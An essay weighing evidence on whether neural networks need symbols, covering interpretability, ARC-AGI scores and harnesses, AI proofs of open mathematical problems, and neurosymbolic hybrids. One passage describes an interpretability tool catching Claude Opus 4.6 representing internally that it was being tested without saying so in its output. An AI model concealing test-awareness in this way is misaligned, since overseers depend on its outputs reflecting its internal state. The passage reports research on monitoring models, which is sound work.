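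Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. In December 2026 the team announced that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that it would now concentrate on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

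Some newer tools translate a model's activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one language model describes a set of activations in words and another tries to reconstruct them from the description. This helped Anthropic detect cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 represented internally that it was being tested but did not write this in its output. But training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee a faithful description, and Lindsey says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The tools also do not provide the step-by-step algorithm at issue in the dispute about symbols.

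Researchers at the company Goodfire are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most individual units in even the largest models are now understandable, and that earlier researchers misread the evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts at random. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that short descriptions can predict when units become active. If they are right, studies like Nikankin and colleagues' will become much easier. Researchers would still have to work out how the units combine, because clearly described units could make up either an algorithm or a collection of shortcuts.

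### The "Whither symbols" assessment

Based on the evidence available in August 2025, Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks now combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples well enough to undermine the traditional case for symbols in the human mind. For instance, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. The five authors include Lake, who created SCAN with Baroni; McCoy, who studied GPT-4's errors on ciphers; and Webb, who worked on both studies of ABA patterns.

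Griffiths and colleagues rely on a distinction by the neuroscientist David Marr. A theory at the computational level describes the problem a system solves, while one at the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses. They think symbols remain useful at the computational level, because language, logic and computer code are symbolic systems and networks learn from them. But if networks without built-in symbols behave like people, that behaviour is no longer good evidence that people use symbols at the algorithmic level.

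They acknowledge large differences. Language models train on trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps 10 million to 100 million, and models trained on that amount are much less capable. Small changes in spelling or tone can still produce unexpected behaviour. One of their main examples has since become weaker. They relied on Lake and Baroni's network as evidence of compositionality, and Goodale and Mascarenhas found gaps in it the following year.

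Griffiths and colleagues' central argument does not require the network to be perfect, because people make mistakes too, but it does depend on how networks work internally. If a network succeeds by building its own variables, its success is little evidence that people think without variables. Griffiths and colleagues accept this and call for research into when one system counts as implementing another.

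### What learned symbols would show

Learned mechanisms like those in Llama3-70B could support either side, depending on the claim.

The results from Yang and colleagues support the critics if their claim is that abstract reasoning needs symbols of some kind, innate or learned. Yang and colleagues say their results can be read as vindicating Fodor and Pylyshyn in this sense. Fodor and Pylyshyn could have replied that such a network merely implements a symbol system. The support is limited, because the roles were only approximately abstract and the same model did arithmetic without any comparable mechanism.

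These results support the connectionists on whether symbols have to be built in. Wu and colleagues' network was not given a procedure for looking up variables but learned one through backpropagation. Marcus had said that networks could bind variables, but he doubted that the usual ones would learn to do it. They did learn it for these tasks when the data were varied enough.

The explanation claim is about why all minds are systematic, and the results support both sides. Li and Webb's networks developed abstract roles or failed to develop them depending on the training data, which supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that the architecture alone does not guarantee systematicity. But sufficiently varied data produced the roles reliably, at least on a very simple task, and Woydt and colleagues said that this kind of training method would answer the challenge.

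The hybrid claim is that a network needs explicit symbolic machinery joined to it. A mechanism that training has distributed over many attention heads is neither explicit nor separate, so it counts against that claim. Critics could broaden the claim to include learned mechanisms, but that would make it much harder to test. External tools such as calculators and proof checkers are a separate matter.

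The most important finding for the reliability claim may be that one network can use several methods at once. Wu and colleagues' network usually took a shortcut when the answer was on the first line of a program, and someone who had checked it only on programs with the answer further down would have missed this.

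## Benchmarks and open mathematical problems since 2019

A network that relies on a shortcut can do well on any test that resembles its training data. Researchers have therefore used tasks where shortcuts and memory should help little, mostly puzzles with unfamiliar rules and, since 2026, mathematical problems that nobody had solved.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that AI researchers were measuring skill when they should have measured the ability to acquire it. Programmers can make a chess program as good as they like by giving it more chess knowledge or more practice games, but its strength then tells them little about how it would do at another game. Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system learns. Much simplified, his formula for a system that reaches a given level of skill is:

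efficiency = generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew at the start, experience is what it then learned from, and generalization difficulty is how far the test differs from that experience. Suppose two students reach the same score, one after 5 worked examples and the other after 5,000. If what each already knew was worth another 5 examples, the first is about 500 times as efficient (5,005 / 10).

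Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, so Chollet also published a set of puzzles, ARC, that keeps the bottom of the fraction small. Each puzzle has only a few examples and requires only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. Here is a puzzle modelled on one from the original set, with digits for colours and 0 for black:

```
Example:   1 0   →   1 0 0 0
           1 1       1 1 0 0
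                     1 0 1 0
                     1 1 1 1

Test:      0 2   →   ?
           2 0
```

The output is twice as wide and twice as high as the input. One possible rule is that every cell grows into a 2 × 2 block of its own colour, but then the first row would be 1 1 0 0. The rule that fits is that every coloured cell turns into a copy of the whole input, and every black cell into a black block. In the test, the copies go in the top right and bottom left, so the answer is a diagonal line of 2s:

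```
0 0 0 2
0 0 2 0
0 2 0 0
2 0 0 0
```

As with Marcus's even numbers, other rules would also fit the example. For instance, the copying might apply only to colour 1. The solver has to choose the rule that people find natural.

### From 3% to 100%

ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, has replaced the original puzzles twice. In 2024 it conceded that a large fraction of the first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, could be solved by brute force and gave little useful information about general intelligence. ARC-AGI-2 has more complex puzzles in the same format. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. People can solve all of the games, some of which ARC Prize keeps hidden to prevent memorization.

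| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | All frontier models | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

The o3 score comes from the 2025 paper by Chollet and others that introduced ARC-AGI-2, and the 95.8% from ARC Prize figures quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Smaller systems also improved. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's yearly contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a top score of 91.25% a year later, and all the winning programs can run offline. A network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached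 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

The two scores for each Astra model on ARC-AGI-3 come from different "harnesses", the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the adapted one also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the higher score to the harness. The adapted harness does account for the last 37 points, but GPT-6 Astra scored the first 62.7 on ARC Prize's standard harness, six months after every frontier model had scored below 1%. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% on the standard harness by December.

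The difference between harnesses also makes the early failures less informative. The Decoder reported that the test's creators took the scores below 1% as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its earlier reasoning. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. Human players remember why they made their last move, so some of the low scores reflected a handicap that the harness imposed.

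GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. That is efficient in terms of actions, but Chollet's formula counts all relevant experience, including what the model learned before the game began. Outsiders do not know how many similar games were in its training. Hiding the test puzzles does not solve this problem, because developers can generate any number of new puzzles in the same style and train on them.

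Chollet and colleagues raised a similar concern in January 2026, before the highest scores. They concluded that frontier models' reasoning was still tied to the knowledge covered in their training, and that this led to new forms of contamination. The concern is more serious for ARC-AGI-2, which has a fixed format, than for games that each have their own controls and goal. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had ranked reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs", while maintaining that artificial general intelligence (AGI) still required new ideas. The foundation has accepted that models can adapt to new puzzles, but now has doubts about whether they can invent ideas. It is preparing ARC-AGI-4 to test this as well as their ability to apply known ideas.

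The results are also hard to reconcile with an argument Marcus made in 2022. His Nautilus essay described a 2021 contest at NetHack, a game that creates a new dungeon each time it is played. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by three to one. Marcus suspected that it won because players cannot memorize the board, and wrote that deep learning systems "frequently stumble when confronted with novelty". NetHack is a much longer game than those in ARC-AGI-3, but ARC-AGI-3 players also face unfamiliar situations, and a language model now handles most of them in fewer moves than people need.

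### Proofs that nobody had written

An unsolved problem is an even better safeguard against memorization, since the training data cannot contain the answer. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The model proved that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the equations break down, in finite time if a smooth external force acts on it. The case without a force remains open.

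People contributed a large share of this result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that everyone agrees it built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had also worked on the problem, and OpenAI put in far greater resources after hearing of progress. Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about who contributed what. The 166-page solution cost OpenAI at least about $15 million in computing.

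In November Alpöge, a number theorist, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, but no ordinary paper. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's statement that it has "full confidence" in the proof. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) points out that people cannot read the proof, so mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet have an explanation they can follow.

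Three other results came between October and December:

- OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it had a version in Lean a day after finding the proof.
- Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. For a grid of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 grid, both are sums of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut of a few thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications, because the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.
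- An internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, which concerns linear operations on a space with infinitely many dimensions. It asks whether every such operation (with some technical conditions) keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. The model found one that does not. The magazine *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that the paper is five pages long and that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument.

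*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

These results are very strong evidence against broad versions of the generalization claim, because they would be close to impossible if networks could only reproduce what they had seen. Several built on human methods, as most human proofs do. The results do not affect Marcus's 1998 argument about units that training never adjusted, because a new proof combines symbols the network saw in training.

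A list of solved problems does not show how often the models failed, because companies publish proofs but seldom publish failed attempts. A model that fails 49 times out of 50 is very useful to a mathematician with a proof checker, which can pick out the correct attempt, but the same failure rate would be disastrous when nobody can check the answer. These records are therefore poor evidence for or against the reliability claim.

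### Did scaling hit a wall?

In March 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits". If he meant that progress was about to stall, he was wrong. The scores and proofs above came later, and the length of the tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, has also kept rising. Even the older method of training larger networks on more text produced further gains. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, an essay from early 2025, Marcus acknowledged that GPT-4 was "one more huge advance" and noted that he had been agnostic about how many such advances were left.

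Marcus has a better case about what happened after GPT-4. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that pure scaling, meaning more data and processors with no change of method, had failed to produce AGI. He noted that Elon Musk's Grok 3 used 15 times as much computing power as Grok 2 and still made elementary mistakes, such as describing to him an earthquake in Montana that never happened. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had echoed his point that scaling laws are not physical laws, and OpenAI had implied that bigger clusters and more data would not be enough for GPT-5. After the NeurIPS conference later that year, Marcus wrote in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that more and more leading researchers had come to agree with him.

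Grok 3's errors show that it was unreliable, but not that the extra computing power achieved nothing. Marcus did not report how much it improved on Grok 2. The developers put much of their effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. That choice is more convincing evidence, and it suggests that enlarging networks alone no longer improved them enough to justify the expense.

Defenders of scaling can reply that Marcus defeated only the narrowest version of their view. He quotes Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, who wrote in 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" But de Freitas also mentioned making models safer and more efficient, so he had more than size in mind. In a broader version, networks keep improving as developers give them more computing power, whether for training on text, for reinforcement learning or for reasoning before each answer. Events since 2022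 have strongly supported this version.

If every new method counts as scaling once it works, the broader version can become as hard to refute as "it merely implements a symbol system". It is reasonable to count inventing a training method as a change of method, and later increasing the computing power used for it as scaling. Marcus himself called extra reasoning time "a new thing to try to scale". ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra illustrate the difference because they cover one model at several levels of reasoning effort. The dollar figures are the total cost of each run.

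| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

On the standard harness, more effort raised the score by 24 points. It also lowered the total cost, because the model solved the games in fewer moves. On the adapted harness, more effort barely changed the score. Preserving the model's earlier reasoning helped more than any increase in effort, which supports the view that some improvements come from using computation differently.

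The scaling claim, as Marcus worded it in 2025, has therefore held up on one point, since the largest gains in reasoning did require new methods. It fails as a warning that progress was nearly over, which is how many people understood the title "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". His 2025 statement that extra reasoning time was "probably not enough to rescue" generative AI was much too pessimistic, at least for mathematics.

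A cleaner test would train a network as large as those of 2026 only to predict text and compare it with a version trained to reason. Sinha and colleagues came closest with a task in which models kept a running total. Larger models did better, but only reasoning models were unaffected by their own earlier mistakes.

### Moved goalposts

Aaronson's post was partly a complaint about people who refuse to be impressed. He wrote that even his most sceptical colleagues twenty years ago would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved major mathematical problems, including the Millennium Problems. Now that it has, he sees a "neverending shell game" in which people say nobody ever doubted the latest achievement and then name another one to wait for. He included himself among those who had been wrong.

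This is a fair complaint about anyone who named such a threshold and dropped it once a model passed it. It applies less directly to Marcus, who did not name a mathematical problem in 2022. He did name reasoning as a weakness, and models have since improved enormously at it. He also named truthfulness, which depends on error rates in ordinary use, and puzzles and proofs don't measure those.

Marcus has been more inclined to credit advances to the neurosymbolic approach he favors. In early 2025 he counted DeepSeek's R1 as partly neurosymbolic because its developers used a rule-based program to check some answers during training. By that standard, his own 1997 networks were also partly neurosymbolic, since a program compared their outputs with the correct numbers.

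Marcus has a stronger argument about GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in a shorthand it had developed, and used these notes to plan. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" because he had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade. The observation supports his view that such models are useful. But in 2022 he recommended joining symbolic machinery to a neural network, and in this case the network produced the symbols itself.

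Some optimists have also changed their standards, by broadening the meaning of "scale" and by treating success on one test as the arrival of general intelligence. In his post, Marcus disputes a claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that Astra amounted to AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and describes its tests as a measure of the gap that remains. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is not enough to meet that definition.

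### Tasks without checkable answers

In 2025 Marcus noted that developers kept demonstrating reasoning models on mathematics and programming. In those fields a program can verify answers, so developers can generate huge amounts of reliable training data. He doubted that the method would work as well in "the open-ended real world", and in September 2026 he still expected Astra to have many problems there.

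The achievements of 2026 in mathematics and games cannot settle whether models will do as well in fields where success is harder to check. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a player either completes a level or does not, so developers can reward success in both automatically. There is also some reason not to assume that ability carries over from one field to another. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, yet it did badly on two-dimensional puzzle games until OpenAI changed two settings. That change was made because someone noticed the low scores and looked for the cause. A similar weakness in legal advice or business planning might go unnoticed for months.

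## Comparisons of systems with and without symbolic components

The proof checker Lean is a symbolic program that applies fixed rules of logic to statements in a formal language. Critics can therefore count some of the mathematical results of 2026 as support for the hybrid claim that success requires neural networks combined with explicit symbolic machinery. Whether the results do support that claim depends on how much the symbolic part contributed and how well the network would have done without it.

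### Four degrees of hybridity

Researchers call a system neurosymbolic if it combines a neural network with symbolic components, but they disagree about how closely the two have to work together. The table lists four degrees of integration, starting with the loosest.

| Degree | What the symbolic part does | Example | What would count against the hybrid claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols only as text | Nothing, because no other program runs what the network writes | GPT-6 Astra's notes on the rules of a game | Almost nothing, since all language models write symbols |
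| Code interpreter | Runs programs that the network writes | A chatbot that uses Python to add up a column of figures | Equally good results with the interpreter switched off |
| Search or proof checker in training | Explores or checks the network's attempts, so that it can learn from the successful ones | AlphaProof | An equally good network trained without one |
| Planner in charge | Chooses every step, while networks recognise objects and carry out movements | A robot that stacks blocks | A network that plans as well by itself |

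The claim that deep learning needs symbolic components is nearly impossible to refute in its weakest form. The strongest form could more easily be proved wrong, because it implies that a separate program should do a network's planning.

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, define neuro-symbolic AI broadly, calling the field a "broad church". They include language models that use code interpreters, but acknowledge in a footnote that people debate whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logical solver. They leave this question open, though whether many ordinary chatbots count as hybrids depends on it. Mättas, Järv and Tammet use a stricter definition in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*. They exclude document retrieval, ordinary tool calls and reasoning in words, unless the network produces something like a program, query or proof that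 a symbolic component then executes or checks.

Belle and Marcus argue that neural networks need symbolic components partly because networks alone cannot guarantee correct outputs. A network assigns a probability to every possible output, including those that break a rule, whereas a symbolic filter can block them. Belle and Marcus think neurosymbolic methods are probably necessary for progress but not sufficient. They find it hard to imagine another rigorous way to ensure correctness, unless one accepts that "scaling is all you need". Their argument leaves out new training methods, which produced much of the progress in reasoning after 2024.

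### From formal to ordinary proofs at the Olympiad

In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two hybrids, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a symbolic engine that derives everything it can from the facts in a geometry problem. If this doesn't produce a proof, the language model adds something to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine runs again. Suppose sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The model might add D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then show that triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, so their angles at B and C match.

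Trieu Trinh and colleagues tested the original AlphaGeometry on 30 Olympiad problems. Its symbolic engine solved 14 alone and 25 with the language model. GPT-4, at that time a general language model without such an engine, solved none when writing in ordinary language.

In AlphaProof, a language model proposes steps in Lean, a search program explores combinations of them, and Lean checks the result. The model then trains on the proofs Lean accepts. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

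A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limits. Their results are not directly comparable with the previous year's, because the problems were different and the underlying models had improved. But some AI entrants in 2025 still answered in Lean, so the two approaches can be compared on the same problems. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of them. Systems with and without a proof checker did about equally well.

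This is good evidence that a network does not need a symbolic component while solving problems of this kind. It is weaker evidence that a network does not need one during training, because the companies disclosed little about how they graded their models' practice proofs.

### Building rules in or connecting a separate program

In October 2025, the computational linguist Shalom Lappin reviewed a wider range of hybrids in *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI*. He distinguished systems that build symbolic structure into a network from systems that connect a network to a separate symbolic program.

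Adding diagrams of sentence grammar to the language models BERT and RoBERTa helped very little, in most cases raising accuracy by only 1% to 2%. Accuracy rose by 2% to 5% in one test on unfamiliar kinds of text, where critics would expect rules to help most. The gains tended to shrink when the ordinary networks had more training data.

Separate symbolic programs looked more promising. In one experiment, GPT-4o did much better on hard optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, when it wrote the problem as a program and passed it to a specialised solver. Llama 3.1 70B did not do well with the same solver. Lappin did not know the cause of the difference, but it may be that a solver is useful only if the network states the problem correctly. He called the advantage of separate systems "still a conjecture".

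Hybrids can also learn from less data. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao gave an example in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, an article from *Nature*. The task was to answer questions about pictures, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A neural network alone needed 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. A hybrid, in which a network recognised the objects and a symbolic program worked out the answer, reached 99% with 70,000 examples and 92% with 7,000.

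### The Tower of Hanoi with a robot arm

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) compared a network with a hybrid on a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which a simulated robot arm moves blocks instead of disks. The network was π0, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained it further on 300 demonstrations, half of which were complete solutions with three blocks. They trained the hybrid on 50 demonstrations of stacking, none of which showed the puzzle being solved.

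The hybrid first infers rules from the demonstrations. Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, give the rule that an earlier version learned for moving disk x₂ from x₃ to x₁:

- Before the move, nothing is on top of x₁ or x₂, x₂ is on x₃, and x₁ is larger than x₂.
- After the move, x₂ is on x₁, and x₃ is free.

A planning program uses such rules to search for a series of legal moves that reaches the goal. Small networks then carry out each move. Duggan and colleagues also tested a version of π0 that received the correct plan as a series of instructions.

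| Task | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with the correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Marcus writes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the result "very much vindicates" Apple's paper on reasoning models, though he concedes that the hybrid was purpose-built. The last column is a problem for this reading, because π0 never finished even when it was given the correct plan and had no planning left to do. Duggan and colleagues attribute the three-block failures mainly to poor execution, such as missing a block and then repeatedly failing to reach it.

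A rough calculation supports them. Solving the puzzle with three blocks takes seven moves. If every move succeeded independently at the rate for single moves, the chances of completing all seven would be:

hybrid: 0.99⁷ ≈ 93%
π0 alone: 0.87⁷ ≈ 38%
π0 with the correct plan: 0.596⁷ ≈ 3%

These figures are close to the measured ones, so differences in handling a single block could explain almost all of the gap. The failures were not independent, since π0 usually finished once it got past the first few steps. Even so, the comparison of 95% with 34% is poor evidence that symbolic planning caused the gap.

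The four-block puzzle is better evidence of a failure to generalise. It was new to both systems, and π0 seemed to repeat the movements for three blocks even when instructed to put the first block somewhere else. Training the hybrid used 0.85 megajoules of energy, compared with 68.5 for π0 alone.

*SkipVLA* (2026) provides a fairer comparison because it uses the same networks with and without a classical planner. On three real pick-and-place tasks, with 20 trials each, the planner improved success, speed and energy use for both networks. It reduced the energy used per successful trial by an average of 29.1% for one network and 52.4% for the other.

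Better training can also greatly improve a network's performance. In *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026), reinforcement learning raised one robot network's success on a set of long tasks from 17.3% to 97.6%. Those tasks were not Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but the result is a reason not to treat π0's 34% as a limit on networks in general. For now, planners have a clear advantage where the rules are simple and demonstrations are scarce.

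### Finding a proof and certifying it

Credit is harder to assign for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge had guided Claude for months. They also relied on Lean and its library, mathlib, which contains over two million lines of formal mathematics written by hundreds or even thousands of people. Marcus doubted that the approach would carry over to biology, business or robotics, where no comparable resources exist.

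He is right that a network did not do this alone, but his point about guidance applies less well to other results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. It is also unclear how much mathlib, the library, contributed to the Riemann proof, which has more than eight times as many lines as mathlib itself. Machine-written code can be verbose, so line counts are weak evidence, but much of the formal mathematics was evidently not already in mathlib.

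A proof checker may do no more than certify a proof that a network has already found, as Lean did for two mathematical results. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) dates OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, to mid-May 2026. A complete Lean version followed in late June. When Claude found an earlier result about the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic had two mathematicians examine it while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

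A checker can also help to find a proof, even if it never suggests a step. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent that proposes proof strategies, checks each step in Lean and has solved nine previously open problems. Suppose that a proof needs 100 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. Without checking, it completes the proof correctly with a probability of:

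0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

If Lean rejects every wrong step and the model gets up to three attempts at each, a step fails only when all three attempts are wrong, which has a probability of 0.05³. The chance of success becomes:

(1 − 0.05³)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent, but the example shows how a program that contributes no ideas could still be indispensable. Lean probably played this role in the Riemann proof, since written versions were more than 250,000 pages long and nobody could have checked that much by hand before building on it.

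Researchers could measure the checker's contribution by giving one model the same problems and computing power under different conditions. In one, the model would work without Lean, and the researchers would check its proofs only at the end. In another, it could use Lean throughout. If it found equally many correct proofs in both, Lean would only be certifying proofs, not helping the model find them. A third condition could provide Lean without mathlib to measure how much the library adds. Testing Lean's role in training would require a model trained without feedback from a proof checker. Such an experiment would be hard to run on a project that depended on months of decisions by one mathematician, but easy to run on several hundred smaller problems.

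Lean's approval also covers only the proof written in Lean. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that OpenAI's Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. Lean's approval therefore establishes the theorem but does not show that the written argument is correct.

### Marcus's prediction about verifiable fields

In his article on the Riemann hypothesis, Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. His December 2024 essay about OpenAI's o3, *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*, supports a similar claim. In it, he gave an early version of his 2025 argument, suggesting that o3 might work only where developers could generate huge numbers of practice problems.

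Marcus deserves credit for expecting uneven progress when some enthusiasts were calling o3 AGI. But the essay explains the unevenness in terms of practice data and does not mention verification. The prediction was also not very risky, because OpenAI had demonstrated o3 almost entirely on mathematics, programming and puzzles. Even a fully correct prediction of this kind would be better evidence of which fields are easiest to train for than of whether a model needs symbolic machinery when it runs.

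### The symbolic code in Claude Code

Marcus made a much broader claim in April 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software. Anthropic had accidentally exposed the program's source code by including a debugging file in a routine update, as Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, much of it if-then rules. He compared it to classical symbolic AI and concluded that Claude Code is "better because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

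The leak does not support that conclusion. *Anatomy of the Claude Code Leak* (johnson00111) describes the code as a harness that assembles the relevant text, sends it to a Claude model, reads the reply, runs any tools the model requested and repeats the cycle. The leak did not include the model's weights, so it cannot show how much of the ability comes from the model. If-then rules also appear in practically every computer program, including the software around much weaker chatbots.

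Running an older model in the same harness, and the current model in a very simple one, would test Marcus's explanation. Harnesses can matter a lot, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, but the better harness there worked mainly by preserving the model's own reasoning. Marcus has a stronger point about tools. When a coding agent runs a program it has written, an interpreter computes the result exactly and reports errors that the model can correct. This is a symbolic contribution at the second of the four degrees.

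### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued for the opposite approach in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that researchers since the 1950s had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into AI, but that search and learning, general methods that use more computing power, kept overtaking these efforts. He told *Nature* in 2025 that the lesson still applied and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake."

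The *Nature* article gives Stockfish, the best chess program, as a counterexample, because it combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of possible moves. But search is one of the two methods Sutton recommended, so Stockfish fits his account as well as Marcus's. Sutton and Marcus disagree more clearly about handwritten knowledge. Lappin's examples support Sutton, because grammar diagrams helped little, and helped less as training data grew. Mathlib supports Marcus, because people wrote much of it by hand and AI systems have built on it. The robot hybrid falls in between, because people designed its planner but it learned its rules from demonstrations.

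Sutton's argument is about what happens as computing power grows, so a hybrid's advantage with 7,000 examples or 50 demonstrations does not refute it. The evidence against him would be stronger if a hybrid kept its advantage after researchers gave the purely neural system far more data and computing power.

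## Forecasts, bets and surveys of experts

Marcus now says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics most, but his essay from that year was about practice data. Optimists also tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were. A bet is harder to misremember, because both sides agree on the wording, the deadline and a judge before anyone knows the result.

Later claims of vindication lack these safeguards. In August 2025, after GPT-5 had disappointed many users, the Fortune article *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that the backlash was "validating" what Marcus had said for years. Marcus had published hundreds of newsletter posts by then, and almost any bad news about AI would have matched some of them. Nobody had agreed beforehand what GPT-5 would have to do to prove him wrong.

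A correct forecast also counts for little if the question was easy. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. When forecasters give probabilities, researchers often use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't):

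score = (probability − outcome)²

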